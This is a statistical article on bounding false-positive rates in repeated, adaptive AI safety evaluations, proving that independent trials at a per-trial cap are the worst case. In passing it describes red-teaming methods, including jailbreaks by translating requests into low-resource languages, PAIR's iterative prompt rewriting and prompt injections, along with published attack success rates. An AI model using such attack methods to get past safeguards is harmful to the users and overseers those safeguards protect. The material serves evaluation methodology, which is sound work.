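# Controlling false positives in repeated, adaptive safety evaluations when each trial's success rate is capped

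## What a false positive is, and why evaluation trials depend on each other

Evaluators measure the safety of an AI system largely by attacking it. A human or automated tester asks the system for something it should refuse, or hides an instruction in a document the system will read, and checks whether the attack worked. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats as an estimate of an underlying probability. Developers now publish these rates for their own models. Anthropic, for example, reported that in one evaluation, with extended thinking and no safeguards, the rate fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Claude Opus 5. Any such rate depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of attempts. An evaluator who wants to say that a system is less safe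 than its developer claims therefore needs to know how often luck alone would produce the same evidence. This is hard to calculate because attackers learn from earlier attempts.

Suppose a developer claims that each attempt to get a harmful output from its system has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, regardless of earlier attempts. An evaluator makes 20 attempts and gets 5 harmful outputs. A system exactly at that limit would produce 2 on average, so 5 seems to count against the claim. How strongly it does depends on how often a system that meets the claim would produce 5 or more.

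### From twenty attempts to a test

Each of the 20 attempts is a *trial*, which has a yes-or-no outcome. A *success* is the outcome that the evaluator counts, here a harmful output, so a success is a bad result for the system. A count of 5 successes means little until the evaluator has fixed the judge, the person or method that decides which outputs are harmful. The choice of judge can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three open-weight models. The mean success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply that lacked a stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for specific and convincing content. Many of the replies from one model just translated the request back into English.

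The *history* of a trial is everything known before it starts, including all earlier outcomes and the evaluator's earlier choices. The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test may reject. In the example, the null hypothesis is that each trial succeeds with probability at most 0.1, given any possible history. This upper limit of 0.1 is called the *cap*.

Before the first trial, the evaluator picks a *threshold*, the number of successes at which to reject the null hypothesis. If the threshold is 5 and a system that respects the cap reaches 5 successes, the rejection is a *false positive*. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that a system that respects the cap reaches the threshold. Evaluators usually choose a maximum for this rate in advance, which statisticians write as alpha and often set at 0.05.

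The textbook way to find the false-positive rate is the binomial formula. If *n* trials are independent and each succeeds with probability exactly *p*, the number of successes *X* satisfies

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The product on the right is the probability of one particular sequence with *i* successes and *n − i* failures. The binomial coefficient is the number of orders in which those successes could occur. For exactly 5 successes in 20 trials at *p* = 0.1, there are 15,504 possible orders, each with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9¹⁵, for a total probability of 0.032. Adding the terms for 6 through 20 gives a probability of 0.043 for at least 5 successes. For at least 6, it is 0.011. Because 0.043 is below the alpha of 0.05, an threshold of 5 allows the evaluator in the example to reject the developer's claim, if the formula applies.

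The 0.043 is the probability of an alarm if the claim is true. It is easy to mistake for the probability that the claim is true after an alarm. To calculate that probability, the evaluator would also need to know how plausible the claim was beforehand.

A *p-value*, calculated after the result is in, is the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Most null hypotheses cover many systems, which give different probabilities. For example, a system that never yields and one that yields a tenth of the time both respect the cap. *(Nearly) optimal P-values for all Bell inequalities* (Elkouss and Wehner, 2015), a paper on experiments in quantum physics, takes the maximum probability over every model that the null hypothesis allows. Without the maximum, a developer could always object that the evaluator had computed the p-value for the wrong compliant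 system.

*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when some stated alternative is true. If each attempt against the system independently has a 0.3 probability of success, the count reaches 5 with probability 0.76. In almost a quarter of evaluations, the test would miss a system three times worse than the developer claims.

### Where the dependence comes from

The binomial formula uses the same *p* and 1 − *p* for every trial, so it is valid only if the chance of success stays the same from trial to trial, regardless of earlier results. Published evaluations often rely on this assumption. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), for example, reports confidence intervals from 250 yes-or-no labels per model using Student's t-distribution, a standard method that is valid only if the labels behave like independent draws.

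Trials in an adaptive evaluation generally depend on each other, because the history influences what the evaluator tries next and attackers reuse what worked. PAIR, one of the automated attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran, uses one language model to rewrite a prompt based on earlier attempts and another to score each reply. It runs for up to three rounds and stops early if it succeeds. The method is designed to make the third attempt more likely to work than the first.

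Prompts also resemble each other, even in a fixed test set where no attacker is learning. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that benchmark authors build their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, so a model that fails on one prompt in a family will probably fail on the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 100 prompts carry about as much information as 53 unrelated ones.

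When trials share a conversation, earlier replies can affect later ones. If a system has already given half of a harmful answer, that half is part of its input when the next message arrives. An agent may also have left files or notes from an earlier attempt. Starting a new conversation for each trial removes the dependence on conversation history, but the evaluator still remembers the last conversation and can use it to choose the next prompt.

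Evaluators also change tactics, often for good reasons. Expert labels are expensive, so it makes sense to use them where the system looks weak. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) describe test suites of 10 to 50 cases in which practitioners choose each case based on the previous results, and note that this violates the assumptions of classical statistics.

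Published figures show some of this dependence. For independent attempts at a fixed probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give this formula but warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts. VentureBeat has similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has them for Claude Opus 5. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

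| Model | Attempts | Success rate, one attempt | Success rate, all attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The Opus 5 row is weak evidence because its rate is rounded to 0.2%, so the expected figure could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7%. The gaps at 100 and 200 attempts are far too large for rounding to explain. Attackers who have failed many times keep failing more often than independence would predict, most likely because some targets are much harder than others. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of variation when they estimated a separate success probability for each of 100 harmful prompts. As they made the model's sampling more random, the average stayed mostly flat while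 the probabilities for individual prompts moved far apart.

If failures cluster, so do successes, which makes the extreme counts that trigger the alarm more likely than the binomial formula allows. The evaluator with 5 successes in 20 trials therefore apparently can't rely on the figure of 0.043. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, conditioning each on the last, has run "one trial, not a hundred", and that independent replication means starting the whole campaign again with no shared state. By that accounting, the running example has a sample size of one.

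### A cap is stronger than an average

Kaur's accounting is right if the evaluator has only an average. The developer in the example claimed more than an average, and the extra claim makes the test possible.

An evaluator has ten attacks, exactly one of which works on the system, and it works every time. The evaluator draws one attack at random and uses it in two trials. Averaged over the draw, each trial succeeds with probability 0.1, so 0.1 is a *marginal bound*, meaning a bound on a trial's success probability averaged over histories. But the two trials always have the same outcome, so the probability of two successes is also 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that the binomial formula gives.

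The system in this example violates a cap of 0.1, because the cap must hold after every possible history, and the second trial is certain to succeed after a success on the first. If the cap held, the first trial would succeed with probability at most 0.1, and the second, given that success, would also succeed with probability at most 0.1. The probability of two successes would then be at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, no matter what the evaluator learned between the trials.

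Over 20 trials, a marginal bound gives much less protection. Suppose a process produces exactly 5 successes at randomly chosen positions with probability 0.4, and none otherwise. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.4 × 5/20 = 0.1 on average, so the marginal bound holds, but the alarm at 5 successes goes off 40% of the time. That is the highest possible false-positive rate, because the expected number of successes is at most 2 and an alarm requires 5, but it is still too high for the test to be useful to an evaluator who expected 4.3%.

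The binomial test remains valid for dependent trials if each trial's chance of success is capped. This follows from *binomial domination*, the result that, under a cap *p*, the number of successes in *n* trials is no more likely to reach any given threshold than if the trials were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) includes this as a lemma for yes-or-no trials that may depend on each other in any way, provided each trial's chance of success stays below its limit given every possible run of earlier outcomes. Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Probability Trees*, prove the corresponding result for trials whose chance of success has a lower bound instead. In physics, Elkouss and Wehner rely on the same fact to use the binomial tail as their p-value even when the behavior of the devices under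 test may depend on everything that has happened to them.

For the running example, this means that a system that stays within the cap will produce a false positive (5 or more successes in 20 trials) at most 4.3% of the time, even if the evaluator reuses attacks, switches tactics halfway or carries on within one long conversation.

Rejecting the cap is evidence only that the success rate exceeded it after some history of trials. The evaluator with ten attacks who finds the working one and repeats it will soon reject the cap, and will be right to, because that attack succeeds every time. But this rejection is no evidence that the system yields to more than one attack in ten on average, and in that example it yields to exactly one in ten. The published single-attempt rates in the table are also averages, so an evaluator who took the 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 as a cap and then rejected it would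 not have refuted the published figure.

### False alarm and false clearance

A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, so its practical meaning depends on which null hypothesis the evaluator chose. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the system keeps to its developer's claim. A false positive is then a false alarm, in which a system that meets the claim fails the test and its release may be delayed for no reason. If the null hypothesis were instead that the system yields dangerously often, rejecting it would clear the system, and a false positive would mean clearing a dangerous one. That test would need a lower bound on each trial's chance of success, whereas this one uses a cap.

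Zhou and colleagues run both kinds of test on the same data. Their "model's null" is that the system performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs. Their "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which the system performs unacceptably. Rejecting the auditor's null means only that the system has passed this auditor's test. In their simulations, systems with a real failure mode often passed when the auditing strategy was weak.

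The two errors are rarely equally bad. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers deploying an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds on whether the model is unsafe. This regulator should allow deployment only if the results are at least a hundred times more likely from an acceptable model than from an unsafe one. The test in the running example was not designed to meet that standard. It limits false alarms to 4.3%, but a system on which each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success would still produce 4 or fewer successes in 24% of evaluations. So if the evaluator had seen 4 successes instead of 5, the developer could not have cited the result as proof of safety.

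## Why independent trials at the cap are the worst case

The 4.3% false-positive rate in the running example depends entirely on binomial domination. This result holds even when the attacker remembers earlier trials and chooses its tactics, which is surprising at first because we might expect these abilities to help it do better than independent coin flips. The proof is short and also shows which assumptions an evaluator can drop.

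### The statement

Write *X*ᵢ = 1 if trial *i* succeeds and *X*ᵢ = 0 if it fails. Suppose that for every trial and every possible history

$$P(X_i = 1 \mid \text{history before trial } i) \le p.$$

Then for every threshold *k*

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_n \ge k) \;\le\; P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \ge k),$$

where Bin(*n*, *p*) is the number of successes in *n* independent trials that each succeed with probability exactly *p*. With *n* = 20, *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 5, the right-hand side is 0.043.

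The "history" in the first formula can be limited to the outcomes of earlier trials, as it is in Benjamin Doerr's *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics*. A cap that holds given everything known before the trial also holds given only those outcomes, because the probability given the outcomes is a weighted average of probabilities that are all at most *p*. The converse is false. Suppose the evaluator with ten attacks, one of which always works and nine of which never do, now picks one at random again before each trial. Anyone who sees the pick knows whether the trial will succeed, so the probability given full knowledge is 0 or 1. Given only the earlier outcomes, it is 0.1 every time, so the theorem applies.

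### Two trials by hand

With two trials, there are only three probabilities to choose. The first trial succeeds with probability *a*. The second succeeds with probability *b* if the first succeeded and *c* if it failed. Under the cap, none of the three can exceed 0.1.

The probability of two successes is *ab*, which is at most 0.01. The probability of at least one success is

$$a + (1-a)c = 1 - (1-a)(1-c),$$

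which grows with both *a* and *c*. It is largest at *a* = *c* = 0.1, where it equals 0.19. Two independent trials at 0.1 give the same two figures, 0.01 and 0.19.

A schemer can't raise the probability of at least one success by keeping *a* low to reach the second trial without a success more often. With *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.1, that probability falls to 0.1, because the schemer gives up its chance on the first trial and the second is still capped at *c*.

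*New Techniques and Tighter Bounds for Local Computation Algorithms* (2014), a computer science paper, proves the theorem for another purpose. It also starts with two variables, in a lemma whose proof splits the probability according to the value of the first. A second lemma covers sequences of any length.

### An adversary with a memory

For longer sequences, we can imagine an adversary who wants to trigger the alarm and controls everything except the cap. Before each trial, the adversary reviews everything that has happened so far and sets the chance of success to any value *a* between 0 and *p*. This adversary has more power than any evaluator or AI system would, even if they colluded.

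Let *V*ₙ(*j*) be the adversary's best chance of getting at least *j* more successes when *n* trials remain. If *j* is 0 the adversary has already won, so *V*ₙ(0) = 1. If no trials remain and *j* is at least 1, the adversary has lost, so *V*₀(*j*) = 0. In all other cases the next trial either succeeds, which leaves *j* − 1 to get, or fails, which leaves *j*:

$$V_n(j) = \max_{0 \le a \le p} \big[\, a\,V_{n-1}(j-1) + (1-a)\,V_{n-1}(j) \,\big].$$

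The expression in brackets is easier to read after a rearrangement:

$$V_{n-1}(j) + a\,\big[\,V_{n-1}(j-1) - V_{n-1}(j)\,\big].$$

The difference that multiplies *a* is the value of one more success. It can't be negative, since any plan that produces at least *j* successes also produces at least *j* − 1. So a larger *a* never hurts the adversary, and the best choice is *a* = *p*, whatever *n* and *j* are. With that choice the equation becomes

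$$V_n(j) = p\,V_{n-1}(j-1) + (1-p)\,V_{n-1}(j).$$

Conditioning on the outcome of the first trial shows that the binomial tail satisfies the same equation. It also has the same starting values, so *V*ₙ(*j*) = P(Bin(*n*, *p*) ≥ *j*).

The recursion tracks only the trials left and the successes still needed, while a real adversary remembers much more. The extra memory doesn't help, because the best move is the same after every history. We can prove this by induction on the number of trials left. With no trials left, the adversary has nothing to choose, so *V*₀ bounds its chance of success. Now suppose that no history with *n* − 1 trials left gives the adversary a better chance than *V*ₙ₋₁. Then from any history with *n* trials left and *j* successes still needed, the chance is at most *a* *V*ₙ₋₁(*j* − 1) + (1 − *a*) *V*ₙ₋₁(*j*) for some *a* up to *p*, which is at most *V*ₙ(*j*). The bound therefore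 holds for every *n*.

In the running example, a success on the first trial raises the adversary's chance of triggering an alarm to 11.5%, and a failure lowers it to 3.5%. An adversary who deliberately fails the first trial therefore has a 3.5% chance overall, compared with 4.3% for one whose success rate is at the cap on every trial. The table shows the chances halfway through the trials.

| Successes in the first 10 trials | Best chance of reaching 5 by trial 20 |
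|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 26.4% |
| 4 | 65.1% |
| 5 or more | 100% |

An adversary with three successes at the halfway point is ahead only because of luck, and knowing this can't raise the 26.4%. If the adversary has played at the cap throughout, the average of the right-hand column, weighted by how often each row occurs, is again 4.3%.

The cap works because it applies to each trial separately, so running one trial at a success rate of 0 doesn't allow the next to run at 0.2. A limit on the average rate would allow this, and an adversary could then keep the rate low in some trials and raise it after the histories where that does the most damage.

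### The same result with tickets

A second proof avoids the recursion with a *coupling*, which means running the real trials and the independent ones side by side. Aspnes (2020) uses a coupling for "almost-independent" variables in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*.

Suppose each trial has a ticket that is live with probability *p*, the cap, independently of the other tickets. If the ticket is dead, the trial fails. If it is live, the trial succeeds with probability *q*/*p*, where *q* is the real system's probability of success given the history so far. Because *q* is at most *p*, *q*/*p* is a valid probability. Overall, the trial succeeds with probability *p* × *q*/*p* = *q*, exactly as in the real evaluation. For example, if the cap is 0.1 and the system's chance of success after some history is 0.04, a trial with a live ticket succeeds 40% of the time.

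Every sequence of outcomes has the same probability in the simulated evaluation as in the real one. In the simulation, each success uses up a live ticket, so five or more successes require at least five live tickets. The number of live tickets is binomial, so the probability of five or more successes is at most 4.3%.

The coupling gives a slightly more general result than the theorem. Because each trial's outcome is at most its own ticket, independent trials at the cap give an upper limit on the probability of any event that extra successes can only make more likely, such as three successes in a row or a high severity-weighted total.

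Aspnes states his lemma for a *Chernoff bound*, a formula that overestimates the tail of a distribution but is easier to work with than the exact sum. This suits the analysis of algorithms, where *n* is large and constants hardly matter. An evaluator with 20 trials should use the exact binomial tail, which Aspnes's coupling justifies just as well. For 5 or more successes in the running example, his Chernoff formula gives 0.21, the sharpest one in *Probabilistic Tools* gives 0.16, and a popular simpler version, exp(−2*λ*²/*n*) for a count that exceeds its mean by *λ*, gives 0.41. An evaluator who used any of these would wrongly conclude that 5 successes were not significant at the 0.05 level.

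### The worst-case null model

No tighter bound is possible from the cap alone, because independent trials that each succeed with probability exactly *p* reach 5 successes in 20 with probability 0.043. These trials respect the cap, so the null hypothesis includes them. They are the *worst-case null model*, the process allowed by the null hypothesis that makes a false positive most likely.

Independent trials at the cap are the worst case for every threshold. A valid p-value requires the maximum, over all compliant systems, of the probability of reaching at least the observed count. Under a cap, this maximum is always the binomial tail, so there is no need to search for the worst system separately at each count.

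Other processes can have the same false-positive rate as independent trials at the cap, because the adversary's choice of *a* matters only while the alarm is still in doubt. Once five successes have occurred, or too few trials remain to reach five, the chance of success can drop to zero without changing that rate. For example, a system that runs at the cap and shuts down after a fifth success still sets off the alarm 4.3% of the time.

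If the success probability falls below the cap while the result is still undecided, the false positive rate drops, often by a lot. A compliant system that yields with probability 0.05 on every attempt produces 5 or more successes in only 0.26% of evaluations. The 4.3% rate is therefore an upper bound for compliant systems, and most will have a far lower rate. Protecting the developer of a system exactly at the cap reduces the test's power, so the test will miss some mild violations.

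### Names and origins

The theorem goes by several names, and Doerr calls its condition *unconditional sequential domination*. One random variable *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every threshold. Doerr's condition holds between a sequence of independent variables and a second sequence if each independent variable stochastically dominates its counterpart in the second sequence, whatever that sequence's earlier outcomes were. Doerr's general lemma covers variables with many possible values, including graded scores, and the yes-or-no version is a corollary.

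Unlike the two proofs above, Doerr's starts with *n* independent variables and replaces them with the real trials one at a time, from the front. After *j* swaps, the sequence has *j* real trials followed by *n* − *j* independent ones. Doerr shows that no swap can raise the probability of reaching the threshold, so the *n* real trials are no more likely to reach it than the *n* independent variables.

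Chen, Dey and Kuhnle (2021), in *Best of Both Worlds*, use the same swapping argument for trials whose success rate has a minimum instead of a cap. They show that a low count is then no more likely than under a binomial distribution with that minimum rate. They needed this for an optimization algorithm that adds items to a solution in parallel rounds, where each round had to make progress often enough regardless of how the earlier rounds had gone. They also show that the expected wait for the first success is at most one divided by the minimum rate.

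Mejía and Uribe-Zapata arrived at the mirror-image result through set theory. They wanted to prove that a certain finite set exists by building it at random, step by step, and showing that the construction works with positive probability. Each step's chance of success depended on the steps before it, so they needed a bound for dependent trials. They obtained one by formalizing the tree diagrams that students draw in probability classes.

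It is unclear who first proved the theorem. Doerr cites only another of his own papers, from 2018, although he traces the use of stochastic domination in his field to work by Droste from 2003 and 2004. Aspnes gives no source for his lemma, but he does give the history of a related inequality for sums of dependent variables. Hoeffding proved it for independent variables in 1963 and remarked that the proof extends to dependent ones, and Azuma worked out the extension in 1967.

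An early use of this result may have been in the study of balls thrown into boxes. Azar, Broder and colleagues (1999), in *Balanced Allocations*, analyzed what happens when *n* balls go into *n* boxes one after another, each into the less full of two boxes picked at random. The fullest box then holds only about ln ln *n* / ln 2 balls, exponentially fewer than with one random choice per ball. The placements depend heavily on each other, but it is easy to cap the probability that a given ball becomes the fifth in its box. This can happen only if both of the boxes it was offered already hold at least four. If at most a fraction *α* of boxes do, the probability is at most *α*², however the earlier balls fell, so a binomial count with success probability *α*² limits the number of such balls. People in several fields have evidently solved the same problem again, which is easy to do because the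 proof takes only half a page.

### What fails under weaker conditions

If an evaluator can't justify a cap, a weaker marginal bound is a poor substitute. In the earlier example, where exactly 5 successes occur in 40% of evaluations, the trials begin violating the cap after the first success. If trial 1 succeeds, four of the remaining 19 trials must also succeed, so trial 2 succeeds with probability 4/19, or 21%. If exactly four of the first 19 trials succeed, the last trial is certain to succeed.

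The argument that made 40% the maximum there is a case of *Markov's inequality*. For any threshold under a marginal bound, it gives

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_n \ge k) \le \frac{np}{k},$$

or 2/5 in the running example. Raising the threshold doesn't rescue the test. At the highest possible threshold, *k* = *n*, the bound is still *p*, and a system that yields on every attempt with probability 0.1 and on none otherwise reaches it. An evaluator who wants to reject a marginal bound of 0.1 at the 0.05 level therefore can't do it by counting successes in a single run, whether the run has twenty trials or twenty thousand.

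Checking that no two trials are correlated isn't enough either, because every pair in a set can be independent when the whole set isn't. Aspnes describes such a set. With four fair coins, each of the 15 non-empty groups of coins can be treated as a trial that succeeds if the group contains an even number of heads. Each trial succeeds with probability 1/2, and any two are independent. But all 15 succeed whenever all four coins land tails, which has probability 1/16, compared with 1/32,768 if the trials were fully independent.

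A more promising condition limits joint successes directly. It requires that for every set *S* of trials

$$P(\text{all trials in } S \text{ succeed}) \le p^{|S|},$$

where |*S*| is the number of trials in the set. Every process with a cap satisfies this *product condition*, since the successes in *S* have to occur one after another and each has probability at most *p* given the ones before. It might seem to be all that a test against high counts could need.

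Limiting the probability of a double success to 0.01, its value for two independent trials at a cap of 0.1, does not ensure that independent trials are the worst case. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability 0.1, but they never both succeed. The probability of at least one success is then 0.2, compared with 0.19 for independent trials. This probability is the sum of the two individual probabilities minus the probability of both, so if the individual probabilities stay fixed, making double successes rarer makes at least one success more likely. The example breaks the cap after a failure: if the first trial fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, which exceeds the 10% cap.

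Chernoff bounds still hold under the product condition, a result that Doerr credits to Panconesi and Srinivasan. Both versions use each trial's own overall success probability in place of *p*, but the argument also works with *p*. The bounds come from the average value of e^(*hX*), where *X* is the count and *h* is a positive number. This average can be written as a sum of terms that each contain the probability that some set of trials all succeed. Every term has a positive coefficient, so replacing each probability with its limit cannot lower the total. The new total is the average for independent trials at *p*, which is therefore an upper bound.

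The loss in the running example is bigger than the step from 0.19 to 0.2 suggests. There are 4,845 ways to pick four trials out of 20, and under the product condition, all four trials in any such group succeed with probability at most 0.0001. The expected number of groups in which all four succeed is therefore at most 0.4845. An evaluation with 5 or more successes contains at least five such groups, so the probability of 5 or more successes is at most 0.4845/5, or 9.7%. A process can reach this bound by producing 5 successes at random positions in 9.7% of evaluations and none in the rest. The same calculation with groups of five gives a bound of 2.6% for 6 or more successes.

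| What the null hypothesis guarantees | Highest chance of 5 or more in 20 | Highest chance of 6 or more in 20 | Lowest threshold valid at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.1 | 4.3% | 1.1% | 5 |
| Product condition with *p* = 0.1 | 9.7% | 2.6% | 6 |
| Marginal bound of 0.1 | 40% | 33% | none |

The product condition requires one extra success from the evaluator, which is tolerable if a cap is out of reach. It covers at least one common design, in which the evaluator draws prompts from a fixed test set without repeating any. Suppose the set has 200 prompts, of which exactly 20 work on the system every time, and the evaluator draws 20. The first draw succeeds with probability 0.1. Each failure removes a prompt that doesn't work, which slightly raises the chance of success on the next draw. After 19 failures in a row, that chance is 20/181, or 11%, which breaks the cap. The evaluator gets at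 least one success 89% of the time, against 88% for independent trials at 0.1, so domination fails at a threshold of 1. At a threshold of 5, the design is safer than independent trials, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, because each success uses up a prompt that works and makes further successes less likely.

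## Stating the claim under test and justifying the cap

The 4.3% false-positive rate in the running example depends on a cap of 0.1, which the developer simply supplied. In a real evaluation, somebody has to state the cap precisely enough to test and explain why it is 0.1 rather than 0.15. Before the first trial, the evaluator should define the event to count, list the permitted attacks, write the claim as a bound that holds after every history, and justify the value of *p*.

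### Writing the claim

Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do) and the sampling protocol. The same model can therefore stay within a cap of 0.1 under one judge and exceed it under another.

The evaluator also has to decide how much effort counts as one trial. Schneier on Security quotes figures in which a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. A cap of 0.1 could hold for single attempts against this model, but it is false if a trial means fifteen attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of count. It gave one attack a success rate of 89%, based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and its rival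 31%, based on a single response. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 has a 98% chance of including at least one harmful response.

Some prompts don't belong in a safety test. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from another published study and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. They judged seven to be borderline and two clearly harmless. An evaluator who counts answers to such prompts as successes may reject a cap that the system meets.

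The list of permitted attacks can describe a class of attacks instead of naming each one, but it should include the setting. Without a setting, a claim like "prompt injections rarely work" isn't testable. VentureBeat reports that one kind of prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts got through 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

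For a permitted attack *a* and a history *h*, let *s*(*a*, *h*) be the probability that the next trial succeeds if the evaluator uses *a* after *h*. The claim is

$$s(a,h) \le p \quad \text{for every permitted attack } a \text{ and every history } h.$$

The evaluator may pick the next attack by any method, including a random one. The probability of success after *h* is then a weighted average over the attacks the evaluator might pick:

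$$P(\text{success} \mid h) = \sum_a P(a \mid h)\, s(a,h) \le p.$$

An average of numbers that are all at most *p* is itself at most *p*, so a claim about attacks becomes a cap on trials, however clever the evaluator is. In the running example, the developer might sign a statement like this:

> When a text message of up to 2,000 words opens a new conversation, this version of the system has at most a 0.1 probability of producing an output that the named judge marks as harmful, whatever happened in earlier trials.

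This wording rules out images, long conversations and later versions of the system. If the evaluator wants to use any of these, the developer has to agree to a broader claim first.

### What supports the number

The evaluator can best justify a cap through randomization. If the evaluator secretly draws one of ten codes afresh for each trial, a system with no access to the draw will guess it with probability 0.1, whatever happened in earlier trials. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the system works. The cap can fail only if the draw is biased or leaks, and the evaluator can check for both.

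In most attack tests, the cap comes from the claim, because randomization can't determine how often a system should refuse a harmful request. Suppose a developer claims that no permitted attack succeeds more than 1% of the time. The cap is then 0.01, and the evaluator needs no evidence for it because it is the number under test. With 20 trials, the threshold is 2 successes, which a compliant system reaches at most 1.7% of the time.

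Few developers make a claim this strong. Anthropic, for example, describes an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. This rate is an average over all the attacks the model encountered, so rejecting a cap of 0.01 on each trial's success rate would not refute it. An evaluator who wants to test that cap has to either get the developer to make the stronger claim or present the cap as their own standard. In the second case, a rejection means that the system falls short of the standard, even if the developer never claimed to meet it.

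The third way to justify the cap is *measurement*, in which the evaluator estimates the cap from earlier data. This is the weakest of the three because the estimate has sampling error and may not hold under different conditions. A rejection could therefore mean either that the system did something it should not have done or that the measured cap was too low.

### When the attacker learns

Suppose the evaluator in the running example tries seven attacks that fail, then on trial 8 finds one that works every time and reuses it through trial 20. The success count is 13, far above the threshold of 5. The developer objects that the evaluator found one weakness and counted it 13 times.

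The objection's validity depends on what the claim covered. If it covered that attack, the claim was false even before trial 8, when nobody knew about the attack, because an attack that always works has a success probability of 1, not 0.1. By learning, the evaluator exposed a violation that random attempts might have missed, so the result wasn't a false positive. But if the attack was outside the permitted list, for example because it used an image, the thirteen successes are no evidence against the claim.

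Repeating a successful attack doesn't help an evaluator whose success was luck. Suppose every permitted attack works exactly 10% of the time and the eighth one tried happens to succeed. If the evaluator repeats it for the remaining twelve trials, each still has a 10% chance of success. The evaluator needs at least four more successes to reach the threshold, and the chance of getting them is 2.6%.

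A cap therefore concerns the best permitted attack, not the average one. A developer who has measured only the average should search for the best attack before signing a claim about every attack. But an evaluator who learns from earlier trials can't test a claim about the average, and Zhou and colleagues say that arbitrary sampling in general can't either.

### Measuring a grader's mistakes

Evaluators often need to measure the cap because a language model does the grading. Suppose the developer claims that no permitted attack ever produces a harmful output. If grading were perfect, one harmful output would refute this claim. But an automatic grader sometimes flags harmless outputs, so one flagged output isn't enough. Under the null hypothesis, every success is a grader error, and the cap is the probability that the grader flags a harmless output.

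To measure this probability, the evaluator gives the grader 100 *controls*, which are outputs that people have already judged harmless. The grader wrongly flags 3 of them.

Using 0.03 as the cap could set the alarm threshold too low, because 0.03 is only an estimate. At that rate, 20 trials produce 3 or more flags 2.1% of the time and 2 or more 12% of the time, so the threshold at the 0.05 level is 3. But a grader with a true error rate of 0.05 makes 3 or fewer mistakes on 100 controls about a quarter of the time, and it would trigger the alarm in 7.5% of evaluations.

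A safer method is to use an upper confidence bound, such as the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities. If the grader makes 3 mistakes in 100, the 97.5% bound is 0.085, the error rate at which 3 or fewer mistakes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Whatever the grader's true error rate, the bound falls below it at most 2.5% of the time.

The evaluator has assigned half of the 0.05 to the risk that the bound is too low, which leaves 0.025 for the test itself. At a cap of 0.085, the chance of 4 or more flags in 20 trials is 8.4% and the chance of 5 or more is 2.3%, so the threshold is 5.

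A false alarm can happen only if the bound fell below the true error rate, or if the bound was at least that rate and the count reached the threshold anyway. Each has probability at most 0.025, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.05. If the true error rate is 0.085, an evaluator who used the plug-in threshold of 3 would raise a false alarm 24% of the time.

| Method | Cap used | Threshold in 20 trials | False alarms if the true error rate is 0.085 |
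|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0.03 | 3 | 24% |
| 97.5% Clopper–Pearson bound | 0.085 | 5 | 2.3% |

The higher threshold reduces power. If the system is bad enough that the grader independently flags one output in five, the count reaches 3 in 79% of evaluations but 5 in only 37%. With 3 mistakes in 100 controls, no other division of the 0.05 lowers the threshold to 4, but more controls at the same error rate would. If the grader wrongly flagged 30 of 1,000 controls, the bound would be 0.043 and the threshold would be 4.

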